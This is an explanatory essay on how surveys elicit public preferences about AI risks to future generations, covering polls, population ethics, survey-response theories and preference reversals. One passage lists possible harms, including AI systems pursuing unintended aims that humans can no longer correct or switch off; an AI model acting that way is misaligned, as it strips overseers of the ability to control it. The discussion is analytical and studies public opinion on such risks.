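# Eliciting stable public preferences about AI risks to future generations

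## What a survey about AI and future generations asks

Pollsters now ask people how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to destroy humanity, whether companies should slow its development, and what governments should require of those companies. In a 2026 poll by the news outlet Politico, 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing it, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Some researchers also ask people to weigh lives saved today against lives saved in later generations.

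A legislator may read such results as a statement of what the public wants for its descendants. Psychologists and economists have spent decades studying how to elicit such judgements, mostly with questions about the environment and risks to life, and they disagree about how much the answers mean. When the questions concern AI and people not yet born, researchers first face the difficulty of working out which question a respondent has answered.

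### One question, four judgements

Take a plain question: should governments pause the development of advanced AI in order to protect people not yet born? Anyone who answers yes or no has, knowingly or not, taken a position on four things:

1. How likely a catastrophe is, with the pause and without it.
2. How bad it would be.
3. How much future people count, compared with people alive now.
4. What should be given up to reduce the risk (later medicines, lost income, perhaps a lead over a rival country).

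Only the judgement of likelihood is a forecast. The others involve values, so no discovery about AI could settle them alone. They also depend on facts. For example, a person deciding what to give up has to guess what people would lose from a pause.

Believing that the danger is real doesn't determine how important people consider it or what they would give up to reduce it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll in which 27% of US voters called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans fear AI models will harm people, but very few want to stop development altogether, because they also want to stay ahead of China and expect medical breakthroughs.

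Some arithmetic helps to show how the judgements combine. Suppose a person decides purely by counting expected lives. (Few respondents do this, but it is the simplest case.) She favours the pause when

Δp × (N + w × F) > C

where Δp is the amount by which she thinks the pause lowers the probability of extinction, N is the number of people alive, F is the number who would live later if humanity survived, w is the weight she gives each of those later people relative to a living one, and C is the cost of the pause, counted in lives. The bracket is her view of how bad extinction would be.

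Two hypothetical respondents, Ana and Ben, agree that 8 billion people are alive and that a pause would cause a million deaths by delaying medicines. Ana thinks the pause would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and she gives the unborn no weight. She concludes that it would save 80 million lives in expectation, so she says yes. Ben thinks the pause would cut the chance by only one in a million, but he counts every future person fully and expects ten trillion of them. He concludes that it would save about 10 million lives in expectation, so he also says yes.

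The pollster records the same answer from Ana and Ben. Ana's answer has nothing to do with future generations, even though the question mentioned them. Ben's depends entirely on them. If he gave them no weight, his total would fall to 8,000 and he would say no. Ana and Ben would also respond to different arguments. Good evidence that a pause barely reduces the risk would change Ana's answer but not Ben's. Ben would change his if he were persuaded that nobody loses by never being born.

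The numbers are invented, but people do have mixed motives. In the October 2026 survey behind the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% chose "too fast". Two people interviewed for the story described worries about the present and the next few years. A truck driver in Minnesota was most worried about job losses, including his own, and another interviewee feared that heavy use of AI would weaken personal connections.

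Respondents also fill gaps in the question. The pause question above does not specify how long the pause would last, how it would be enforced or whether China would join. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, point out that people faced with a stylised choice add whatever features they need to make it real enough to answer, and that people who misunderstand or mistrust the choice as stated may evaluate a different one. A respondent who assumes that only American companies would stop is evaluating a different policy from one who imagines a treaty.

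### Preference, attitude and belief

Three words need fixed meanings, because pollsters and journalists often swap them.

A *belief* is a view about what is true or likely. "AI will probably not wipe us out" is a belief, and it can be mistaken.

A *preference* is a ranking of options that a person would act on or stand by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, of the form "A prefers X to Y", and contrasts it with matters of fact and with words like "good" that evaluate one thing alone. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. These results fit a single consistent ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, so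 they don't show that the public changed its mind. Support for a ban can be measured only against a stated alternative.

An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable feeling towards something. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, list several ways in which attitudes differ from preferences. People form attitudes towards one object at a time, so their attitudes to two objects may not predict which they would choose in a direct comparison. Attitudes also depend on how the object is described, so people react differently to the same packaged meat labelled "5% fat" or "95% fat-free". And the feeling towards a large set of similar things often comes from picturing one typical member, in which case the size of the set doesn't affect it. A person who reacts to extinction in this way may feel much the same about losing eight billion lives as about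 losing ten trillion, so Ben's arithmetic would not describe her attitude.

People can hold strong, orderly attitudes without having a fixed rate at which they would trade one good for another. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a 1979 study in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to rate how serious a death from a given cause was for society, as a multiple or fraction of a standard loss of money. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. If people had a money value for such deaths, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost the same. A death from alcohol was rated 0.91 times as serious as the larger loss and 0.89 times as serious as the smaller one, which implies a cost of about $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. Across 34 causes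 of death, the two groups' average multipliers correlated at 0.94, so people knew which deaths they found worse, even though the implied dollar values depended on the standard the researchers chose.

Similarly, a respondent may care sincerely about her great-grandchildren's world and have no answer, even a rough one, to how many present lives she would give up for it. The usual theory of choice assumes that people can rank any two options or call them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways in which a ranking can have gaps. Reflection might fill the gap in exactly one way, it might fill it in several ways with nothing in the person to decide between them, or it might not fill it at all, as with someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids or the giant panda would be worse. If a survey requires an answer, respondents will give one in all three cases, and their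 answers will not show which case applies.

### Which future people, and which harm

"Future generations" can mean people who will live in any case and whose lives AI may make worse, or people who will never live if humanity dies out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* gives a clear example of harm to the first group, in which someone sets a booby-trap now that later injures people who would have existed anyway. Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, which is terrible on almost any view, but there would be no one afterwards for it to harm.

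Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of those later people is a further loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that on a *person-affecting* view, an act can be wrong only if it harms somebody who does or will exist. On an *impersonal* view, we compare whole outcomes, regardless of who lives in them. Jan Narveson summarized the person-affecting intuition by saying that we favour "making people happy" and are neutral about "making happy people". A respondent who shares that intuition might give great weight to people who will be born anyway and none to people whose births extinction would prevent, which a single w in the formula cannot represent.

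The distinction needs a qualification, because the existence of almost every particular future person depends on what we do. If someone's conception had been delayed by moments, a different person would very probably have been born, so almost any large policy changes who gets born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts that the philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars. The European Commission estimates that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies. A long pause in AI, or the lack of one, would surely alter who meets whom on a far larger scale. So "people who will live in any case" has to mean that there will be people, whoever they are.

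Harm to future generations is a problem for a strict person-affecting view. If AI damages the world of 2150, the people living then would not have existed without the history that caused the damage, so as long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that any of them is worse off. Few philosophers conclude that the damage is acceptable. Many reject the person-affecting view instead, and others try to repair it. Poll respondents will rarely get this far, but they do picture someone when they read "future generations", and the pollster does not find out who that is.

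The harms also differ. Floris (2026) writes that present decisions about risks such as AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could determine the well-being of distant future people, or whether they exist at all. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while several other outcomes would leave people alive but worse off for generations. Humans might lose control of the world to AI systems that nobody can correct or switch off. A government or company might use AI to entrench its power so firmly that no later election or revolt could remove it. Slower social damage could also last if children inherit it.

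How someone ranks extinction against three centuries of unshakeable tyranny depends on which future people she has in mind. If only those who will exist matter, the tyranny may be worse for the future. If every possible life counts, extinction may be far worse, provided that life under the tyranny is still worth living. People with either view could say that they want to protect future generations from AI.

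Polls rarely separate these cases. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October 2026 survey in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% of greater economic inequality. As reported, these items don't specify a time span, so someone worried about inequality may have been thinking of the next ten years.

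### Why the case is hard to survey

Unfamiliarity is the obvious obstacle. Gregory and colleagues rank goods by how much experience people have of buying them. Groceries come first, and their prices reflect fairly well what people want. Appliances, cars and houses come next. Clean air, wilderness and endangered species come last, and the value people place on them may not correspond to any sum of money. The survival of humanity over many centuries is even further from ordinary purchases, so many people may have no settled view to report. When Reuters and Ipsos asked in September 2026 whether slowing AI would be good or bad, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

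Practice might help with an unfamiliar task. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, discuss the hypothesis that people choose inconsistently at first and discover stable preferences with enough repetition. The evidence is mixed, though in several experiments people's choices became more consistent with experience. People cannot get this kind of experience with extinction, because nobody has lived through it and nobody would be left to learn from a wrong choice. Even with the survivable harms, the people who answered the survey will not be the ones who find out whether they chose well.

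Respondents also have to judge probabilities that are disputed and sometimes very small. Some AI researchers put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while other people think it negligible, so respondents have no agreed figure to use. Even someone who accepts a high figure may think that a particular law would lower it by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point, and people handle such small numbers badly. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident at a chemical plant was and tested whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to do so, in particular comparison scenarios from elsewhere on the probability scale. Car accidents can serve as a comparison for chemical plant accidents, but it is much less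 clear what could serve as one for human extinction.

Fear adds to the difficulty because it can lead to *probability neglect*, the tendency to focus on a dreadful outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. *Dreadful possibilities, neglected probabilities* describes how people may value removing two such risks almost equally even when one is at least twenty times as likely as the other. If respondents treat extinction this way, researchers cannot infer from their support for a pause what probability they had in mind.

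Anyone who wants to use these surveys therefore has to establish whether the answers are stable and what they are evidence of. Answers are stable if the same person would rank the options the same way next month, or after reading an equivalent question in different words. They might be evidence of the size of the danger, the value people place on the unborn, the amount they would pay, or only how they feel about AI. Stability doesn't settle which of these it is. Even if Ana said yes every year for twenty years, her answers would not show that she gives the unborn no weight.

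## Whether survey answers report preferences or create them

Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have disputed the common assumption that survey respondents already held the opinions they report. When a poll finds that 48% of Americans favour a pause in AI development, for example, some of them may not have favoured it before they were asked. Some researchers think that many respondents have no opinion and pick an answer anyway. Others think that respondents have several conflicting thoughts and answer from whichever ones they happen to recall. Psychologists who study decisions argue that people often form a preference while they answer, partly from cues in the question, and call the result a *constructed preference*.

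### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a study in which interviewers put the same policy questions to the same Americans three times over four years. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews. Coin tosses would have produced ten. (Converse estimated from roll-call votes that for members of Congress the figure would be about eighteen.)

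Converse found that answers from the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If answers had changed because people's opinions were drifting, the second interview should have predicted the third better. He could explain this result by dividing the public into people whose opinions never changed and people who answered at random. People with fixed opinions give the same answers over any interval, and people answering at random repeat an answer only by chance, so the length of the interval makes no difference.

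Suppose a share s of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else answers by tossing a fair coin. The share who take the same side twice is then s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is 65%, s is 30% and the other 70% are guessing. A quarter of those guessing would give the same answer three times in a row by chance, so about 17 in every 100 respondents would look perfectly consistent without having an opinion.

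Converse's model fitted the answers almost perfectly on only one question, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had real opinions on that question. On the other questions, a few people seemed to have genuinely changed sides. Answers were also less stable on subjects further from daily life. People's answers were more stable on jobs and race than on foreign aid, and their party loyalty was far more stable than their views on any policy.

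Christopher Achen (1975) argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that vague questions and response categories were to blame instead. Because of this vagueness, a person with a fixed position may give different answers on different days. Achen estimated the vagueness, applied his estimate to the earlier findings, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to it. The pattern over three interviews can't settle the dispute, because it would also appear if every answer were a fixed position plus a new error.

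Converse had a reply to those who blamed unstable answers on the wording of the questions. People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave substantially more stable answers to the standard question on that issue than other people did. The stability of their answers began to approach that of party loyalty, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared about the subject.

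### Answers from whatever comes to mind

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman 1992) describes a teacher who, in May 1987, wanted the US government to spend more because the country faced a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The paper uses this case against both Converse, who attributed unstable answers to a lack of opinions, and Achen, who attributed them to measurement error. The teacher plainly had opinions, so Converse's explanation is wrong here, and "measurement error" is an odd name for two emphatic answers given for different reasons.

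John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people hold opposing *considerations*, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. Someone answering a survey question averages the considerations that come to mind at that moment. This depends partly on chance, though people are more likely to recall considerations they have thought about recently.

Suppose a woman has six reasons to support a policy and four to oppose it, all equally weighty. If she recalls one at random, she says yes 60% of the time. If she recalls three and goes with the majority, she says yes 67% of the time. If she recalls all ten, she always says yes. On this account, a person's answers vary because she has reasons on both sides and recalls only some of them each time, not because she has none.

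Zaller and Feldman tested the idea in a two-wave survey, with 457 people in the first wave and 360 in the second. Some respondents were asked to say what came to mind before they answered a question, and roughly three-quarters of them expressed some conflict across the two waves. Among those who explained their answers just afterwards, 36% to 48% did, depending on the issue. The correlation between people's reported thoughts and their answers was about 0.4 when the thoughts came first and 0.7 when they came afterwards. The lower figure is probably safer, because people explaining an answer they have just given may be justifying it, although Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the gap to recording errors.

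The model also accounts for effects of question order. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States. The share was 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, presumably because that question brought fairness to mind.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

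The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a way to make people rank the same two options in opposite orders, and they could predict the direction. Chance differences in what a person recalls would not explain this, because such differences would make the person's answers scatter around some overall leaning.

In the first of three experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was:

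- the *P bet*, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- the *$ bet*, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the P bet pays $3.95 and the $ bet $3.94, so a student who cared only about average winnings would have almost no reason to prefer either. The other pairs also offered a choice between a likely small win and an unlikely large one. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

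Across six pairs, choices and prices combined as follows:

| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the P bet, they still put a higher price on the $ bet five times out of six, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time they chose a P bet. Students rarely did the opposite, choosing the $ bet but putting a higher price on the P bet. They also rated the strength of each choice from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Their ratings were just as high when they later contradicted themselves as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

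Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people simplify a hard task. A student naming a price starts from the amount he could win, $16 or $4, and lowers it to account for the odds and the possible loss. He doesn't lower it enough, which inflates the price of the $ bet. A student choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare their odds or losses directly.

The effect persisted in another of the experiments, in which 14 students played for real money after long individual instruction and went through every choice and every price three times. Eleven reversed their preferences at least some of the time. The experimenters then interviewed eleven students and tried to talk them out of the reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how the experimenter could drain their winnings, and two refused to change anything.

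Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview shows how a student's inconsistent answers could lose him points. He had three times chosen a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, yet he priced the safer bet at 400 and the riskier one at 550. Lichtenstein proposed to sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one he preferred, and buy that back for 401. This would leave him with no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could then repeat the trades. He saw the problem at once but could not find an answer to change. He said he would not be happier playing the riskier bet and would cut its price below 400 only to "make myself look rational".

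Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same thing among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes the effect outside gambling, in an experiment where people considered two payments: $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When they chose between them, 74% took the earlier one. When they stated what each was worth in cash today, 75% put the higher value on the later one. Whether most of these people seem patient therefore depends on whether a researcher asks them to choose or to state a price.

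The gap was even larger in another study Slovic describes, where people weighed lives against money. Asked to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives over the one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other groups received the same problem with one figure missing and supplied the number that would make the programmes equally good, a method called *matching*. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

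### The argument from reversals

*Procedure invariance* is the requirement that logically equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking of options. Choosing and pricing count as equivalent because anyone who values one bet at $6 and another at $4, and who likes more money better than less, ought to choose the first. The case for construction can then be set out in three steps:

1. A person who already holds a ranking of two options will give that ranking whichever equivalent method a researcher uses.
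2. People's rankings change with the method.
3. So people did not already hold the rankings they gave. They constructed them while answering.

Skeptics have repeatedly tested the claim that people's rankings change with the method used to elicit them, and it has held up. The conclusion that people therefore have no preference to report is much less secure.

#### Random error

Achen's explanation of unstable opinions suggests one reply. Perhaps people do hold one ranking and just slip when they report it. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would follow. Suppose a proportion p of responses come from a true preference for the P bet, and people report the opposite of their true preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Call the cells in the top row of the table a and b, and those in the bottom row c and d. The two error rates cancel out, leaving

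p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

With the students' figures, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no rates of slipping fit the table exactly.

This is a little less decisive than it looks. If the students had tossed a coin for every choice and priced the $ bet higher 88% of the time, the cells would have been roughly 6%, 44%, 6% and 44%, which isn't far from the real ones. But the choices weren't random, because they responded to the bets. In an experiment with 49 pairs, students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. People were attending to different things in the two tasks, since the size of the loss had no effect on the relative prices, and the size of the prize affected prices but not choices.

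Random error is still common in surveys. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked the same people identical two-option questions twice within one survey, with similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time. Better wording made little difference, which counts against Achen's explanation. Holding the immediately preceding question constant also made little difference, which counts against one version of Zaller and Feldman's. Jenke and King conclude that people have preferences but that their decisions are partly random. In one test, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate, and 45% still failed to vote for A in at least one of four contests.

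Most of their questions, however, compared invented candidates on a list of attributes. Respondents couldn't have ranked these candidates beforehand and had to work out a ranking on the spot from more general preferences, so the questions are a poor test of whether people hold opinions on real policies. The randomness in answers worked out this way may explain why a quarter of people change their answer when asked the same question again, and statisticians can often correct for that. It can't explain why most people switch in the same direction when the researcher changes the method.

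#### A real preference and a faulty scale

When people rank two options differently by choosing between them than by pricing them, a defender of held preferences can argue that one of the methods is faulty, rather than that people have no preference. Similarly, if two scales disagree about which of two parcels is heavier, we conclude that one scale is faulty, not that the parcels have no weight.

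Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman ran a study that gives this reply some support. If someone chose the P bet but priced it at $4 and the $ bet at $6, the researchers would have her choose between each bet and a sum in between, such as $5. If she took the $5 over the $ bet, then by her own choices she had overpriced that bet. Overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. In only 10% were the choices themselves circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. So most people who reversed had a consistent ranking in their choices, which their prices didn't match.

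Slovic and his colleagues decline to call the choices the true preferences, and the road safety problem shows why. When people chose, they seem to have gone by the more important feature, lives saved, and largely ignored the cost, which is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to defend. Few of us would want to call these answers the accurate ones merely because they are choices. Still, the argument from reversals proves only that at least one of the two answers misreports any ranking the person held. Showing that both do would require evidence that no method has a better claim to accuracy than the others.

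#### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott hypothesized that people can discover stable preferences, but need practice, feedback and incentives to do so. In 1979 he and David Grether ran experiments intended to discredit preference reversals, with a design that addressed thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Economists who raised the stakes or simplified the task also failed to remove them. However, Slovic reports that two later teams eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

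Those results fit Plott's hypothesis, but the penalties may instead have taught people to be consistent without revealing preferences they already had. The student in the transcript could have stopped losing points by lowering one price, but by his own account the new price would have been false. People can also become consistent around an arbitrary starting figure. Better evidence of discovery would be if people who began with different methods converged on the same ranking without being penalised for inconsistency. People cannot get this kind of practice with extinction.

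#### Dispositions that the question partly hides

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, argued that researchers had concentrated on decisions where context can matter most and had neglected *inherent preferences*, which are dispositions a person has before encountering an option. For example, someone may be disposed to love a food she has never tasted, even if her answers to a questionnaire about it depend heavily on the wording.

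This reply has some support outside consumer research. People ranked causes of death in much the same order whichever sum of money they compared them with. In Converse's study, party loyalty stayed stable while answers to policy questions changed. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, revised his position in this direction. He still thinks people sample considerations, but he also thinks polls miss latent opinions, which may surface and matter only later. His example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time did not show such strong feeling, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right.

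Anyone can claim that the public has a hidden disposition to support their cause. A campaigner can say that people secretly want AI stopped, and an AI company can say that they secretly want the medicines AI could help develop. These claims need independent evidence, such as how people act once the issue affects them, or a ranking that stays the same under several methods. Evidence from behavior is hard to find when the issue is the welfare of people in 2200.

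Preference reversals are good evidence that people often lack a fixed exchange rate between two goods, but not that they care about neither or have no idea which matters more to them.

### Where AI and later generations fit

In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) observe that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* describes a range of positions on how much people have to work out. At one end, people have *articulated values*, a ready answer to every question, and the researcher only has to ask properly. At the other, they have only *basic values* and must derive everything else. On most questions, most people fall somewhere between, with settled views on some matters that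 help them reach a view on others.

Questions about AI and future generations fall at several points along this range. Many people have probably thought about whether they want their descendants to live well, so their answers may report a preference they already held. They are much less likely to have a ready answer about whether governments should pause AI. Zaller and Feldman's model fits this question well because respondents have reasons on both sides, such as fear of harm, hope for new medicines and rivalry with China. Someone who has just read about job losses may recall different reasons from someone whose father is waiting for a new cancer drug. Converse's account may fit other respondents. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI would be good or bad, about a third of respondents were unsure or gave no answer, and some of them would have guessed if the poll had offered only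 "yes" and "no".

Questions about how many present lives a person would give up to save a larger number in two centuries are close to the basic-values end. Hardly anyone has had reason to form such an exchange rate, so respondents must construct one. The experiments with delayed payments and road safety suggest that the rate they construct will depend on the elicitation method.

Open-ended questions may not avoid the problem, even though the researcher supplies no options. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI language model should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read them as "top of mind" preferences rather than considered or complete views. They thought the answers probably reflected what people had recently seen in the media and how well they knew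 AI.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by sources or expert consensus, others wanted all sides of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought were being suppressed. They all favour the word "truth", but might well disagree about which of two actual answers was better. People who support "protecting future generations" could easily disagree just as much about what it means.

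The wording of an open-ended question can also cue particular answers. This one gave professional help and storytelling as examples of settings where an AI might behave differently, and many of the people who wanted it to adapt mentioned those same settings.

About a fifth of respondents asked for safety, mostly protection from harmful content or from people who would misuse the system. Few raised anything like a threat to humanity. Five mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and one mentioned Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that unprompted answers can reveal underlying attitudes because they show what people consider most important when they aren't given a list. That claim seems too strong for attitudes about extinction, because the question was about how a chatbot should behave, and a person who worried a great deal about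 extinction could have answered it fully without mentioning the subject. No respondent asked for democracy either, but that doesn't show that none of them values it.

Asking people to put a price on protecting later generations would probably reverse some of the preferences they express when asked to choose. Slovic describes a study in which people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed in this way. Cleaner air is the nobler choice, but computers have familiar prices. The survival of future generations is nobler still and has no market price. If the same mechanism operates, people will tend to choose reducing the risk from AI over an ordinary private benefit, but put a higher cash value on the private benefit. Campaigners on either side could then get the result they wanted from an honest survey by choosing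 which of the two questions to ask.

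## What counts as a stable preference

If the choice of question can decide the result of an honest survey, one remedy is to question the same people again, or in a different way, and rely only on the answers that stay consistent. However, researchers use "stable" for several kinds of consistency.

### Four kinds of stability

Imagine that a polling company keeps going back to the same people to ask whether governments should pause the development of advanced AI.

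Every month for a year, a polling company asks Carla whether AI development should pause, and she says yes. She also says yes when the company asks whether development should continue without a break, because she tends to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. A friend could turn her against the pause in a minute by mentioning delayed cancer drugs. Her answer is stable over time, but not when the question is reversed or when she hears a counterargument.

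People can give *the same answer across equivalent questions* and still change their minds easily. Suppose Dev has just watched a documentary about AI. In one long interview, he supports a pause in AI development however the question is worded, opposes continuing without one, and ranks it first in a list of policies. A month later he has forgotten the documentary and opposes the pause just as consistently. A good argument would have changed his mind sooner.

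If everyone in a town of 10,000 chose their answer by tossing a coin before each monthly interview, support for the pause would stay close to 50%, although about half the residents would change their answer each time. Any individual changes that cancel out will produce this kind of *stable average over unstable individuals*. *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers measured people's willingness to take risks on two occasions. Individuals' results changed, but the overall results barely did.

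Farid's answers depend on his mood and on the wording, but he distrusts everyone who argues about AI, so no argument affects him. He shows only *resistance to new arguments*.

News reports of polls mostly give the average, which may be all a legislator needs to predict a referendum. But an average can stay stable for years without anyone holding a preference, as it could in a town where every resident answered polls by tossing a coin.

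Resistance to arguments is the hardest of these to interpret, because people with firm values should change their answers when they learn new facts. Evidence that a pause barely reduces the risk would change Ana's answer, but not the value she places on living people. A fair test therefore has to separate factual arguments from arguments about values.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a March 2024 survey in which researchers told three groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and gave a fourth group no date. People given early dates were not significantly more alarmed than people given late ones. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about these risks "stubborn", though some respondents may not have believed the date they were given.

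By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%. The respondents had chosen to attend, and a share that started at 93% had little room to rise.

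### Telling real change from error

Researchers usually measure stability over time with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. It is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if their earlier answers don't help predict their later ones. If everyone became one point more worried about AI, the correlation would still be 1.

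Suppose the correlation between two surveys a year apart is 0.50. Many people may have changed their minds, or nobody may have, and people just reported their views imprecisely both times. Two surveys aren't enough to tell which happened. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third survey, or *wave*, can be enough under certain assumptions. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* sets out the method.

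Treat each answer as the person's underlying view plus a random error. Let ρ be the *reliability* of the question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. (This is narrower than test-retest reliability, which mixes error with change.) Let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's underlying views at waves 1 and 2, and s₂₃ the same for waves 2 and 3. The three correlations that a researcher can observe are then

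r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Error lowers each correlation by the same factor, ρ, however long the interval. Real change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation more over a longer interval. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₂₃ and dividing by r₁₃ cancels the change and leaves the reliability:

ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Similarly, s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃.

In an invented example, responses correlate at 0.50 between waves 1 and 2, 0.50 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.45 between waves 1 and 3. The reliability is 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.45, or 0.56. The underlying views correlate at 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90, from wave 1 to wave 2. Someone who saw only the first two waves might think that people's views had changed a lot, although most of the instability was noise.

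The correlation over the longest interval makes all the difference. In each row of this table, r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.50:

| Correlation between waves 1 and 3 | Reliability of the question | Correlation of underlying views, waves 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the top row, people report their views perfectly but those views change a great deal, while in the bottom row nobody's view changes. Converse found the pattern in the bottom row, and Heise's formulas can't settle the dispute between Converse and Achen about it.

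The method depends on three assumptions:

- The question is equally reliable in every wave. This fails if people learn about AI between surveys and start to answer more precisely. Wiley and Wiley later proposed a version that holds the amount of error constant instead, so that reliability can vary between waves.
- Errors are random and unrelated to one another. This fails if people remember a careless answer and repeat it.
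- A person's view at wave 3 depends on her view at wave 2, and wave 1 adds nothing further. This fails if people change their minds for a while and then change back.

Preferences that shift when people make a choice can shift back afterward. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features of jobs, such as a short commute or a private office. The students then chose between two job offers with those features and rated the features again. After choosing, they liked the features of their chosen job more and minded its drawbacks less. The average score for this shift rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it, then fell to 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the ratings returned to their starting level within 15 minutes.

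If people were in the middle of such a shift during wave 2 of a survey, Heise's formulas would treat the shift as error, even though people meant what they said. The job experiment also suggests that question order matters. Someone who has just chosen an AI policy will probably rate the considerations in its favour more highly than she did before or will next week. A pollster who asks for her reasons straight after the choice will find them unusually coherent.

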